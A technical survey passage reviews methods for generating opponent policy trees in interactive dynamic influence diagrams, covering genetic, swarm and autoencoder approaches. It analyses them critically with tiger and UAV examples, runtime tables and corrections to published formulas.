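The choice of paths is not unique either. This matrix has 26 sets of three independent paths, but only eight of these sets contain paths that fit together in one tree. Elimination in the usual left-to-right order would select $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_7$, but $h_1$ and $h_2$ prescribe different actions after the same history. Pan and colleagues give no rule for finding a compatible set. No such set exists if the known trees begin with different actions, because each known tree must contain at least one selected path, or the selected columns could not reproduce its row, and a new tree cannot begin with two different actions. The program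 would then have to use only some of the selected paths in each new tree.

### Sampling the remaining branches

To fill the open branches, the program needs a model of *j*'s own decision problem.

1. Convert *j*'s dynamic influence diagram into a Bayesian network, which has only chance nodes. *j*'s decisions become chance nodes, and so do its payoffs, after the program rescales them to look like probabilities. Enter the selected paths.
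2. Draw a random starting belief for *j*.
3. Draw an observation according to its probability, and give *j* the action with the highest payoff at that step. Continue until the tree is complete.
4. Add the tree to the list and recompute a score for the list's diversity, which a later section defines.
5. Stop when the score no longer rises or the list reaches a size limit.

The third step considers only the immediate payoff, so the sampled *j* is shortsighted. In an earlier example, *j* was 95% sure that the tiger was on the left and had two steps to go. Listening first was worth 6.2, compared with 3.8 for opening the right-hand door at once, but the sampled *j* would open the door because that has the higher immediate payoff. This shortsightedness is useful because it produces trees that a *j* who plans ahead would never follow.

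The fixed paths limit how far the new trees can depart from the old ones. Suppose one fixed path is (L, GL, L, GL, OR), from the careful tree. Every sampled tree then listens after a first growl on the left, so the program will never produce the gambler.

### Results of the sampling method

Pan and colleagues compared three versions of *i*. One planned against only the known trees, and the other two also planned against sampled trees. One of those two selected new trees by path diversity, which counts distinct paths, and the other by frame diversity, which also counts distinct trees and partial trees. In the tiger problem, they started with six known trees and added three for *T* = 3 and four for *T* = 4. Over 50 games against each opponent, *i* earned the most with frame diversity in almost every case. Its results with path diversity were uneven and sometimes poor.

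They then gave *i* four known and four sampled trees and tested it against opponents that matched none of the eight. Frame diversity again did best, while path diversity did about as well as the known trees alone. One opponent at *T* = 4 behaved so erratically that every version did badly against it.

Some of the advantage may come from the choice of baseline. The baseline *i*, which had only the known trees, acted at random whenever it could not recognise *j*'s actions. A random choice among the three tiger actions loses about 30 on average under the standard payoffs, whatever *i* believes, whereas listening loses 1. Listening in those cases would have made *i* a stronger baseline.

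In the UAV problem, both kinds of sampled list usually beat the known trees alone. At *T* = 4, path diversity did poorly against fugitives that flew almost straight to the safe house. Pan and colleagues explain that path diversity favours trees with different routes and so misses the general direction of travel.

The running time depends mainly on the number of known trees. The table gives the seconds needed to generate and select trees for *T* = 3.

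| Known trees (*M*) | Tiger, path diversity | Tiger, frame diversity | UAV, path diversity | UAV, frame diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 2.37 | 6.86 |
| 4 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.94 | 9.26 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 4.49 | 10.43 | 10.54 |
| 6 | 41.56 | 76.32 | 17.14 | 10.46 |
| 7 | 328.43 | 442.94 | 42.76 | 81.96 |

An extra time step makes much less difference. With seven known trees and path diversity, the tiger problem took 330 seconds at *T* = 4, compared with 328 at *T* = 3. Pan and colleagues say that the UAV problem takes longer because it is larger, but the tiger problem is slower with six or more known trees. This may be because the tiger problem has few plausible trees, so a sampler that already has six or seven mostly draws duplicates.

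### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, breeds new ones from the best and discards the worst. Zeng and colleagues applied this to policy trees in 2021, and their method can generate trees that differ much more from the known ones than sampling can.

The program first writes each tree as a list of actions, layer by layer from the root. The observations are the same in every tree, so the list can leave them out. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Ev-IDID*, number the tiger actions 0 for open left, 1 for open right and 2 for listen. The tree (L, L, OL, OL, OR, L, OL) then becomes 2200120. Each generation has five steps:

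1. Compute the fitness of every tree.
2. Pick pairs of parents, favouring the fitter trees.
3. With probability 0.8, cross a pair. The program picks two random cut points and replaces the first parent's actions between them with the second parent's.
4. With probability 0.1, mutate the offspring by changing one action at random.
5. Pool the old and new trees, leave out duplicates and keep the ten fittest.

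Crossover can produce behaviours that no starting belief explains. Suppose one parent is the tree of an agent *j* that starts 95% sure the tiger is on the left, and the other is its mirror image. In both trees, *j* breaks ties by opening the door early. The program replaces the first parent's third to sixth actions with the second parent's.

| | Step 1 | GL | GR | GL, GL | GL, GR | GR, GL | GR, GR |
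|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | L | OR | L | L | L | OR | L |
| Second parent | L | L | OL | L | OL | L | L |
| Child | L | OR | OL | L | OL | L | L |

Like the gambler, the child listens once and then opens the door opposite the growl. They differ only in one last action, which cannot affect *i* in the standard three-step game. So the search can find an opponent that an expert varying *j*'s starting belief would miss.

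The stray last action comes from the encoding. In that position, the second parent opens the left door after listening twice, but the child has just opened the right door and doesn't know where the tiger is. Listing the actions layer by layer holds the same information as listing them branch by branch, and Zeng and colleagues call the two equivalent, but crossover treats them differently. With a branch-by-branch list, the program could have swapped the whole branch after a growl on the right, and the child would have been exactly the gambler.

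### What the fitness score favours

A tree's fitness is the total reward *j* can expect from following it. This depends on *j*'s starting belief, which a newly bred tree does not specify. Zeng and colleagues therefore search a grid of beliefs and use the one that gives the tree its highest expected reward.

They could have avoided the search. For a fixed tree *H*, the expected reward is

$$F(H) = \sum_s b_0(s)\, V_H(s),$$

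where $b_0$ is the starting belief and $V_H(s)$ is the expected reward if the true state is $s$. This is a weighted average of the values $V_H(s)$, so it can never exceed the largest of them, and *j* reaches that maximum by being certain of the best state. For a fugitive that could start on any of 25 squares, the program needs only 25 evaluations. A grid with steps of 0.1 has about 131 million beliefs.

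The formula also shows which players the score favours. Each tree gets credit for the reward it would earn if *j* were certain from the start and right. These are the scores in the standard three-step tiger game:

| *j*'s behaviour | Most favourable expected reward |
|---|---|
| Open the right door once, whatever the growls | 8.0 |
| First parent in the crossover example | 7.8 |
| Listen twice, open right only after two growls on the left | 4.9 |
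| Careful tree | 2.7 |
| Gambler | −8.5 |

The child in the example scores −11.8 because its last action loses so many points, so the search can produce a gambler but will probably discard it in the same generation. Ten trees reach the maximum score of 8, five for each door, and the population in the experiments was also ten. In the standard game, a search that ran long enough would therefore end with only players who are certain where the tiger is and ignore every growl.

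Zeng and colleagues add a local search to replace trees that score about the same under many beliefs. The program changes one action at a time in such a tree, starting with the earliest, to find a neighbouring tree to use instead. The careful tree is worth 2.7 under every starting belief, so it is the kind of tree this step would replace.

### Results of genetic search

Zeng and colleagues started with ten models of *j* in the tiger problem, and the search converged within 50 generations at horizons of three, four and five steps. They then had *i* play opponents from a set of 20 candidates. In one comparison at *T* = 3, *i* averaged about −7 with the evolved trees and about −20 with the original method. Their version of the game is harsher than the standard one because the tiger eats both agents if either opens its door alone. In the standard game, −7 would be a poor result, since *i* could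 limit its loss to 3 by listening at every step.

In the UAV problem, *i*'s average reward was above zero and higher than with the original method. But the results varied widely from run to run, because *i* lost a great deal whenever it lost track of the fugitive.

The search adds most to the running time when the original problem is quick to solve. The table gives the seconds each method spent on modelling.

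| Problem | Steps | Original method | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 1.25 | 18.16 |
| Tiger | 4 | 23.25 | 80.04 |
| Tiger | 5 | 682.33 | 1,080.48 |
| UAV | 3 | 7.21 | 82.30 |
| UAV | 4 | 466.13 | 1,561.20 |

In the tiger problem, genetic search took more than 14 times as long at three steps but only 1.6 times as long at five. Playing the test games also took about twice as long with the larger set of trees.

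Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not measure the diversity of the population as a whole, and that it changes actions at random although early actions matter more than late ones.

### Several populations and the Ev-IDID tool

Running several populations side by side can keep a genetic search from settling on a single type of tree. In Ma and colleagues' version, each population evolves separately, but some trees move between populations in every generation. At the end, the program takes the *K* trees from one population that together cover the most behaviours. This is a better final step than taking the *K* fittest, although which trees survive until then still depends on fitness.

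*An Evolutionary Framework for Modelling Unknown Behaviours of Other Agents* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach further and tested it on two problems. Ma and colleagues also built Ev-IDID, a program that lets users load a problem, choose among older and newer I-DID algorithms, run test games and view the resulting policy trees for both agents. The diagrams can be opened in GeNIe, a general program for Bayesian networks and influence diagrams.

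### Particle swarms

Pan and colleagues (2025) object that genetic search generates each behaviour separately, even though the candidates all describe the same agent in the same environment and differ only in the agent's initial beliefs. They propose two methods from swarm intelligence, a family of algorithms in which many simple searchers influence each other.

The first, PSB, adapts particle swarm optimisation. In the usual form of that algorithm, each particle is a point in space that moves towards the best points found so far. Here a particle's position is a policy tree, written as a list of actions, so Pan and colleagues had to define what movement means. A particle's velocity is a list of possible changes, each with a position in the tree, a new action and a probability. They use four operations:

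- Subtracting one tree from another (⊖) lists the positions where they differ, and gives each change a probability of $1/|A_j|$.
- Multiplying a velocity by a number (⊗) multiplies its probabilities, up to a maximum of 1.
- Merging two velocities (⊎) adds the probabilities of identical changes, again up to 1, and keeps the other changes as they are.
- Adding a velocity to a tree (⊕) makes each change with its stated probability.

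In each iteration, the program lists the changes that would turn the particle's tree, $p$, into the fittest tree of the current iteration, and those that would turn it into the fittest tree so far:

$$d_{\text{now}} = p_{\text{now}} \ominus p, \qquad d_{\text{best}} = p_{\text{best}} \ominus p.$$

It then merges both lists with the particle's old velocity, $v$, and applies the result to the tree:

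$$v' = (\omega \otimes v) \uplus (c_1 \otimes d_{\text{now}}) \uplus (c_2 \otimes d_{\text{best}}), \qquad p' = p \oplus v'.$$

The number ω controls how much of its previous velocity the particle keeps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ control how strongly the two best trees attract it. Fitness is again *j*'s expected reward.

Suppose a particle holds the careful tree and has no velocity yet. Both best trees have *j* listen twice and then open the right door whatever it hears. The careful tree differs from them in three of its four final actions. Pan and colleagues use $c_1 = 0.4$ and $c_2 = 0.5$ for the three-step tiger problem, so each of the three actions changes to "open right" with probability 0.4/3 + 0.5/3 = 0.3. There is a 34% chance that none of them changes in this iteration. If the best trees stay the same, the particle's tree will eventually become one that ignores the growls.

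A particle can pick up new actions only from its initial velocity and from the two best trees. If the initial velocities are empty, an action that appears in none of the known trees at a given position can never appear there. In particle swarm optimisation, each particle is usually also drawn to the best position it has found so far, which helps keep the particles apart. PSB replaces that position with the current best tree, which is the same for every particle.

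Pan and colleagues say they aim to choose the *K* most diverse trees, but PSB returns the *K* fittest. Any diversity in the final list is therefore a by-product of the search.

### Ant colonies

The second method, ACB, adapts ant colony optimisation, which imitates ants that follow each other's scent trails to food. An ant also holds a tree as a list of actions. A shared table stores an amount of scent, $\Gamma_{a,l}$, for each action *a* at each position *l* in the tree. An ant usually picks the action with the most scent, but with probability ε it tries another action. After each iteration, the program updates the table by

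$$\Gamma^{n+1}_{a,l} = (1-\rho)\,\Gamma^{n}_{a,l} + \sum_{\text{ants}} \gamma_{a,l},$$

where ρ is the share of old scent that evaporates. Each ant that takes action *a* at position *l* deposits $\gamma_{a,l}$, which is *j*'s expected immediate reward for that action. After a set number of iterations, the program keeps the *K* fittest trees.

This rule works badly if rewards are negative, as they often are in the tiger problem. At an even belief, listening is worth −1 and opening either door −45. Suppose eight ants all listen at the first step in each of two iterations, with ρ = 0.5. The scent for listening goes from −1 to −8.5 and then to −12.25, because each ant deposits another −1. No ant opens a door, so the scent for opening one halves from −45 to −22.5 and then to −11.25. After two iterations, opening a door has the higher score only because no ant has tried it. The program would need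 to shift all the rewards above zero for the scent to guide the ants properly.

### The convergence guarantee

Pan and colleagues present a bound on how closely the generated behaviours approach *j*'s true behaviour. Let σ be the total error in the predicted probabilities of *j*'s actions at the worst time step. After *N* iterations, the bound is

$$\Pr(T\sigma \le \varphi) \ge 1 - |A_j|\,T\, e^{-2TN\varphi^2/(r|A_j|^2)},$$

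where *r* stands for the randomness of the search, which in ACB is ε. For the three-step tiger problem, with 200 iterations, *r* = 0.1 and φ = 0.3, the exponent is −120. It would then be practically certain that the predictions are within 0.1 of the truth at every step.

This bound cannot be right, because the search uses no information about which *j* it will face. The same predictions would have to be within 0.1 of both the careful player, who always listens at the second step, and the gambler, who always opens a door there. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which would apply to repeated samples of *j*'s behaviour. Pan and colleagues apply it to iterations of the search, which sample only the program's own output. Running the program for longer brings that output closer to high-scoring trees, which may be unrelated to *j*'s behaviour.

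They then use the formula from Chen and colleagues to turn σ into a limit on *i*'s loss. That limit depends on an accurate σ, which they could obtain only by observing *j*.

### Results of the swarm methods

In the experiments, the search started with eight known models and kept the 12 fittest trees after up to 200 iterations. In the tiger problem, both swarm methods produced more diverse trees than genetic search. The swarm methods also generally earned *i* more, whether or not its list contained *j*'s true behaviour. When the true behaviour was missing, all three searches beat the exact method, which plans against only the original models. PSB usually did best in the UAV problem too, but genetic search beat ACB at *T* = 4.

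The comparison somewhat favours the swarm methods, because Pan and colleagues tuned the swarm methods' settings separately for each problem and horizon but report no similar tuning for genetic search. They chose the settings by checking *i*'s reward against eight models of *j*. In their significance tests, the results listed for PSB against ACB imply that ACB was better, although Pan and colleagues write the opposite. The labels in those rows are probably reversed.

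PSB takes little more time than the exact method when the diagram itself is slow to solve. For a five-step tiger game, the exact method took 1,199 seconds, PSB 1,278, ACB 1,346 and genetic search 1,468. For a four-step UAV chase, the times were 407, 604, 1,027 and 637 seconds, in the same order.

Pan and colleagues also tried the methods with more agents and a horizon of five. In this version of the tiger problem, *i* receives the money only if all the agents open the door together. The UAV problem uses an 11 × 11 grid. The table gives *i*'s average reward over 50 games.

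| Problem | Other agents | Genetic search | PSB | ACB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | −3.13 | 3.56 | 1.22 |
| Tiger | 5 | 0.43 | 3.34 | 2.23 |
| Tiger | 7 | −0.32 | 2.35 | 0.48 |
| UAV | 3 | 19.10 | 34.12 | 25.89 |
| UAV | 5 | 23.11 | 38.42 | 29.78 |
| UAV | 7 | 18.76 | 36.17 | 20.10 |

PSB took from 40 minutes on the smallest of these tiger problems to 277 minutes on the largest UAV problem. Genetic search was slower on every problem, taking between 80 and 313 minutes.

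In a further experiment, a manager planned against six employees. Each employee could work for themselves, for the group or for both, or resign. The employees shared a bonus pool, so they had reasons both to cooperate and to compete. With *T* = 6, the manager earned an average of 4.8 with PSB, 4.1 with ACB and 2.3 with genetic search. The program generated each employee's behaviours independently, so it could not represent employees who coordinate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not fully exploit the relationships among several agents.

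### What the methods need to know about the other agent

The sampler uses *j*'s payoffs to choose individual actions, and the genetic and swarm methods use them to score whole trees. All these methods also need a description of how *j*'s actions change the state and how accurate its observations are. The 2025 paper recommends the swarm methods for applications with little domain knowledge, but they still require a full specification of *j*'s decision problem, except for its starting belief. Learning trees from records does not require this specification.

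The methods are best suited to cases where *i* knows *j*'s aims but not *j*'s beliefs. They can also cover some players who reason badly. The sampler produces impatient players, and crossover produces inconsistent ones, although selection tends to remove them.

If *i* is wrong about what *j* wants, the search can make *i*'s list worse. Suppose the fugitive is really a decoy whose job is to lead the chaser away from another aircraft. The search scores trees by how well they get the fugitive to the safe house, so trees that send it away from there score badly. A genetic search would discard them, even any from the original list, unless the program kept the known trees separately. The longer the search ran, the more confidently *i* would prepare for a fugitive heading to the safe house.

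Zeng and colleagues suggest looking for a fitness measure that does not depend on a decision model. In the 2022 paper, Pan and colleagues say it is still an open question which behaviours count as sound, given what *i* already knows about *j*. In *Generative Methods for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Pan, Xiang and colleagues return to records of past play and generate new behaviours when the records are scarce.

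## Generating new behaviours with neural networks

The genetic and swarm searches need *j*'s payoffs, and trees learned from records often have gaps. A neural network trained on records might avoid both problems by producing complete trees that resemble *j*'s past play. In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed such a method, using a variational autoencoder, and called it the first use of neural networks to solve I-DIDs. Other researchers, including Papoudakis and Albrecht, had already used variational autoencoders to model opponents.

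### How a variational autoencoder works

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from what it should be. An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input, here a policy tree, into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code.

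An ordinary autoencoder gives each input one fixed code. Training never covers the codes in between, so they may decode to nonsense. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) had the encoder produce a range of codes for each input. The encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the program draws the number from the bell curve (Gaussian distribution) they define. The decoder has to rebuild the input from any code in that range, so nearby codes come to produce similar outputs.

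The program draws the code in two steps. It first draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then computes

$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, the code is 0.7. Keeping the noise separate lets the program calculate how to improve the encoder, because with ε fixed, raising μ by 0.1 would raise the code by 0.1.

The loss has two terms. For an input made of zeros and ones, the reconstruction term adds up

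$$-\left[x \ln \tilde{x} + (1-x)\ln(1-\tilde{x})\right]$$

over all the bits, where $x$ is the true bit and $\tilde{x}$ is the decoder's output, a number between 0 and 1. If the true bits are 0001 and the outputs are 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the total is 0.49. It would be zero for a perfect reconstruction.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which an earlier section used to compare beliefs. Here it measures how far the encoder's distribution for an input is from the standard Gaussian:

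$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The sum is over the numbers in the code. *KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) derives this formula step by step. For a single number with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the divergence is 0.82. It reaches its minimum of zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1.

Reconstruction is easiest if every input has its own narrow range of codes, but the divergence term pushes all the ranges towards the standard Gaussian. Training settles on a compromise in which similar inputs have overlapping ranges and few codes near the centre are unused. To generate something new, the program can draw a code from the standard Gaussian and decode it.

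### From one long record to incomplete trees

The 2024 method starts from a single long record of *j*'s actions and observations and builds a training set of trees in four steps:

1. Split the record into consecutive pieces of *T* steps. Each piece is a policy path, and its share is the fraction of pieces that are identical to it.
2. Group the paths by first action, and within each group by the sequence of observations.
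3. Choose a first action at random, weighted by its share. Then, for each possible sequence of observations, choose one of the recorded paths that match it, again weighted by share.
4. Join the chosen paths into a tree.

The program repeats the last two steps until it has as many trees as the user wants. A 60-step record of the tiger problem gives 20 three-step paths, and a path that occurs five times has a share of 0.25. (The published pseudo-code gives the number of pieces as *T*/*L*, where *L* is the length of the record, but *L*/*T* is clearly meant.)

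The weighted choice in the third step also needs a correction. As printed, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the shares until the total reaches that number, and takes the last path if it never does. But the shares of the paths that match one sequence of observations add up to less than 1. If two paths have shares of 0.25 and 0.10, the program picks the second 75% of the time instead of the correct 29%. Rescaling the shares to sum to 1 would fix this.

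The program chooses a path for each sequence of observations separately, so the paths in a tree can contradict each other. Suppose *j* plays some three-step tiger games like the careful player and others like the gambler. The program might choose the careful path (L, GL, L, GL, OR) for two growls on the left, and the gambler's path (L, GL, OR, GR, L) for a growl on the left followed by one on the right. After the first growl, *j* listens again in the careful path but opens the right door in the gambler's. In the published encoding procedure, the later path overwrites the earlier one, so *j* opens the right door after one growl on the left and opens it again if the next growl is also on the left, which neither player does.

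Overwriting also changes how often the trees contain each behaviour. If 10% of the pieces come from the gambler, *j* opens a door after a first growl on the left in about 18% of the assembled trees, a figure determined by the path for "left, then right". After a first growl on the right, *j* opens a door in about 7%, determined by the path for two growls on the right. The gambler produces a larger share of the "left, then right" pieces because its second growl comes after it has opened a door and is unrelated to its first.

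A cut can also hide the observation that led to an action, as in the earlier StarCraft example. If the program cuts a careful player's three-step tiger games into four-step pieces, the second piece begins at the second step of the second game. If the player hears two growls on the left in that game, the piece starts with (L, GL, OR), just as the gambler's games do.

### Encoding a tree as a string of bits

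The network needs an input of fixed length, so Pan and colleagues devised an encoding called Zig-Zag One-Hot. It lists the tree's actions layer by layer from the root, as the genetic search does, and adds an "empty" action for nodes the record does not cover. Each action then becomes a group of bits with a single 1. The three tiger actions and the empty action give four symbols: 1000 for empty, 0100 for open left, 0010 for open right and 0001 for listen.

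The table encodes the incomplete tree from the section on learning, in which the careful player's action after two growls on the right is missing.

| Growls so far | Action | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Listen | 0001 |
| GL | Listen | 0001 |
| GR | Listen | 0001 |
| GL, GL | Open right | 0010 |
| GL, GR | Listen | 0001 |
| GR, GL | Listen | 0001 |
| GR, GR | Empty | 1000 |

Seven nodes with four bits each give an input of 28 bits. A four-step UAV tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes and six symbols, so it needs 510 bits.

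The published formula for a node's position in the list has the wrong divisor. For path *i*, counting from 1, it divides *i* − 1 by $|\Omega_j|^{t-1}$. The divisor should be $|\Omega_j|^{T-t}$, the number of paths that pass through each node at step *t*. The published formula is correct for the middle layer of a three-step tree, but it puts the last actions of all four tiger paths in position 4 and never fills positions 5 to 7.

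### Giving early actions more weight

The standard reconstruction loss treats every bit alike, so a mistake at the root costs no more than a mistake at one leaf. Yet the root action is on every path, while a leaf action is on only one. A wrong early action can also change the state for the rest of the game, and *i* has more steps left in which to suffer from the wrong prediction. Pan and colleagues therefore multiply each bit's reconstruction error by

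$$w = \ln(1 + h),$$

where *h* is the height of the node to which the bit belongs. Leaves have height 1 and the root has height *T*. For *T* = 3 the weights are:

| Layer | Height | Weight of each node | Tiger nodes | Share of total weight | Share without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 3 | 1.39 | 1 | 22% | 14% |
| Second step | 2 | 1.10 | 2 | 35% | 29% |
| Third step | 1 | 0.69 | 4 | 44% | 57% |

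An error of 0.49, as in the earlier example, therefore adds 0.67 to the loss at the root but 0.34 at a leaf.

This correction is mild, because each layer has more nodes than the one above it. In the standard three-step tiger game, the last layer still has 44% of the weight, even though *j*'s last action cannot affect *i*. In a four-step UAV tree, the correction lowers the total weight of the 64 leaves from 75% to 64% and raises the root's weight from 1.2% to 2.3%. Dividing each node's weight by the number of nodes in its layer would emphasise early actions much more.

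The code is too short to preserve every difference between trees, and training with the weights favours codes that preserve differences in early actions. For a given set of codes, the weights do not change the best output for any bit, because they multiply that bit's error by the same amount in every tree.

The printed formula does not assign the weights to the right nodes. For bit *k*, it takes the height of node number

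$$\left\lfloor \frac{k-1}{N} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where *N* is the number of nodes and the brackets mean rounding down. In the tiger problem *N* is 7, but each node has only four bits. Bits 1 to 7 would all get the root's weight, although bits 5 to 7 belong to the second node. Two of the four leaves would get the weight of the middle layer, and a third would get it for one of its bits. In the UAV problem with *T* = 4, no bit would get a leaf's weight at all. The correct divisor is the number of bits per node, $|A_j| + 1$, which is 4 for the tiger and 6 for the UAV. Pan and colleagues use that number elsewhere in the paper, when they cut the vector back into actions.

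The divergence term appears with its sign reversed. The paper defines it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\left(1 + \ln \sigma_j^2 - \mu_j^2 - \sigma_j^2\right)$$

and adds it to a loss that training is supposed to minimise. Kingma and Welling give the same expression, but as minus the divergence, in a quantity to be maximised. The error may have arisen when Pan and colleagues turned that quantity into a loss. With σ = 1, the correct term is 0 for a mean of 0 and 50 for a mean of 10. The printed version gives 0 and −50, so it would reward the encoder for moving codes ever further from the centre, and the loss would have no minimum.

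The paper also halves the reconstruction term, which is equivalent to doubling the weight on the divergence. This is legitimate, but the standard loss weights the two terms equally.

None of these errors shows that the program was wrong. A program with the reversed sign would probably have failed to train properly, so at least that mistake is probably only in the text. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the corrected formulas.

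### Producing complete trees

After training, the program picks a tree from the training set at random, encodes it, adds the noise and decodes the result. At each node it takes the action with the highest output, so if the outputs were 0.05 for empty, 0.1 for each door and 0.8 for listening, it would take listening. It repeats this until it has a large set of trees, then keeps *K* of them based on frame diversity or a confidence score, which the next section explains.

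The program starts from the codes of recorded trees rather than from random draws across the whole code space, so the new trees tend to be variations on the recorded ones. The noise determines how far they depart from the originals.

Pan and colleagues say that the decoded trees are complete, but the procedure does not guarantee it. The decoder can choose the empty action, and the published loss rewards it for reproducing gaps in the training trees. A program could exclude the empty action and choose the best of the others. It could also leave empty nodes out of the training loss, so that the network never learns to reproduce them.

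Excluding the empty action helps only if some training trees have an action at the node in question. This is less likely than it might seem, because the program leaves the same gaps in every tree with the same first action. A final action is missing from these trees when the record contains no path with that first action and the sequence of observations leading to the node.

Suppose *j* always listens first, and none of the 20 paths has a growl on the right followed by one on the left. There is a 6.5% chance of this if *j* is the careful player. Every training tree is then empty at that leaf. The decoder learns to give "empty" an output near 1 and the three real actions outputs near 0, and which of the three is largest depends on chance in training. The action chosen for that leaf is therefore no better informed than one filled in at random, which is the approach the method was meant to replace.

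If *j* sometimes starts with a different action, the network can fill the gap using trees that begin with that action. In the UAV problem, it might use the behaviour of a fugitive that first flew east to predict the behaviour of one that first flew north. This is reasonable if the fugitive's later moves depend mainly on its latest observations. Gaps are common in this problem because a four-step tree has 64 observation sequences for each of five first actions, or 320 combinations. A record of 400 steps gives only 100 paths, so at least 220 combinations have no data.

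### The comparison of seven algorithms

Pan and colleagues tested the method on the tiger and UAV problems with horizons of three and four steps, and averaged *i*'s reward over 50 games. They compared seven algorithms, which used the same solver for *i*'s diagram and differed only in the candidate trees. Three did not use the autoencoder: the original method with only the known models, genetic search, and the 2022 sampling method with frame diversity. The other four used autoencoder trees:

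- One selected trees by frame diversity.
- One selected them by the confidence score.
- One selected them at random.
- One used the confidence score, but trained the network without the node weights.

In the tiger problem, the original method used six known models, and the other methods used either their ten highest-ranked trees or ten random ones. The sampling method and the autoencoder with either score earned more than the original method. The sampling method and the autoencoder with the confidence score did about equally well, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the problem. They also report that the autoencoder methods beat genetic search, and that training worked better with the node weights than without them.

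The UAV results depended more on the horizon. At *T* = 3, genetic search, the autoencoder without node weights and the full method with the confidence score all did better than the other four methods, so the node weights made little difference. At *T* = 4, the full method did best and the other two fell behind. Pan and colleagues credit both the node weights and the confidence score. But the version without node weights also used the confidence score, so its worse result at *T* = 4 is evidence only for the node weights.

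It is not obvious why the weights should matter more with one extra step, since they reduce the leaves' share of the loss by about 11 percentage points at both horizons. It may be because an early mistake has longer to do damage in a four-step game. Pan and colleagues plot the rewards without printing the values, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference could be chance.

The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses the assembled trees without a network and fills any gaps at random or by the compatibility test. Random assembly already mixes recorded paths into new trees, so without this baseline the experiments cannot show how much of the improvement over the original method comes from the autoencoder. The original method also had only six candidates instead of ten.

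### The Wasserstein adversarial autoencoder

In January 2026, Pan and colleagues extended the approach into a framework called the generative interactive dynamic influence diagram (GI-DID), which can use various kinds of generative network. Their new network, the Wasserstein divergence adversarial autoencoder (WDAE), combines two earlier ideas.

The first is the adversarial autoencoder. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015) replaces the divergence formula with a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the encoder's codes apart from random draws from a target distribution. The encoder in turn learns to produce codes that the discriminator cannot distinguish from those draws. The target can be any distribution the program can sample from, and the codes for one input no longer have to follow a bell curve.

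Adversarial training could help the network keep different behaviours apart. The divergence in a variational autoencoder pushes the codes for each tree towards the same bell curve. If the push is too strong, the careful player and the gambler get the same range of codes, and the decoder can only produce a blend of the two. The adversarial version requires only that the codes for all the trees together match the bell curve. If half the trees are the careful player's and half are the gambler's, the careful player's codes can fill the left half of the curve and the gambler's the right half.

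The second idea is to use a different measure of the gap between two distributions, the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If all the codes are at 3 and the target is at 0, the distance is 3. Moving the codes to 2 reduces the distance to 2, so training has a clear direction even though the distributions do not overlap. An ordinary discriminator that already separates them perfectly gives much less guidance.

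To compute this distance, a network called the critic gives every value a score, and training makes the difference between the two average scores as large as possible. The score must not change faster than the value. In the example, scoring each value by its own size gives the correct difference of 3. Without the limit, multiplying all the scores by ten would give 30. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which introduced the method for generating images, enforced the limit by keeping the critic's adjustable numbers within a fixed range, but called this "a clearly terrible way" to enforce it. In *Wasserstein Divergence for GANs*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2017) proposed the Wasserstein divergence, a relaxed version of the distance that does not need the limit.

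The WDAE presumably uses this divergence to match the codes to their target. Pan and colleagues report that the method improved I-DID performance on two classic problems and produced more diverse behaviours. Better-spread codes could explain the greater diversity, but they add no information about what *j* does in situations the record does not cover.

### Whether the network can go beyond the record

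In the 2024 paper, Pan and colleagues say that the generated trees stay close to the distribution of the historical data and that the method can model unexpected behaviours. These claims are compatible only if "unexpected" means new combinations of things that *j* has already done.

Suppose the decoder is flexible enough to minimise the reconstruction loss exactly. Its output for bit *k* at code *z* is then

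$$\tilde{x}_k(z) = \frac{\sum_n q(z \mid x_n)\, x_{n,k}}{\sum_n q(z \mid x_n)},$$

where $x_{n,k}$ is bit *k* of training tree *n*, and $q(z \mid x_n)$ is the probability density that the encoder gives to code *z* for that tree. This is a weighted average of the training trees, with the most weight on trees that could have produced the code. If no training tree has *j* opening the left door at a certain node, the output for that action is zero at every code. The network will never choose it unless every real action there has an output of zero, as in the gaps described above.

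The decoder can produce new combinations only if the training set is varied enough. With only two different complete trees, the average moves from one to the other as the code changes, and every node switches at the same point, so an ideal decoder would produce only those two trees. With three trees, it can produce a new one. For example, three fugitive trees might be identical except after three observations at the second step. In each tree, the fugitive stays put after a different one of these observations and flies north after the other two. At a code that fits all three trees equally well, two of the three trees favour flying north after each observation, so the decoded fugitive flies north after all three, which none of the recorded fugitives did.

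Real decoders make errors, which can produce other combinations. The formula does little to predict what a real network will do at codes far from those of any training tree. The resulting trees are new, but there is no particular reason to expect *j* to follow them.

Much of the variety may come from the assembly step rather than the network. If the record contains both careful and gambling paths, the procedure can assemble eight different trees, including one in which *j* gambles after a growl on the left and plays carefully after a growl on the right. Those eight trees cover all four combinations of careful and gambling second moves. In the standard three-step game, only that combination matters to *i*, so the network cannot add a useful behaviour.

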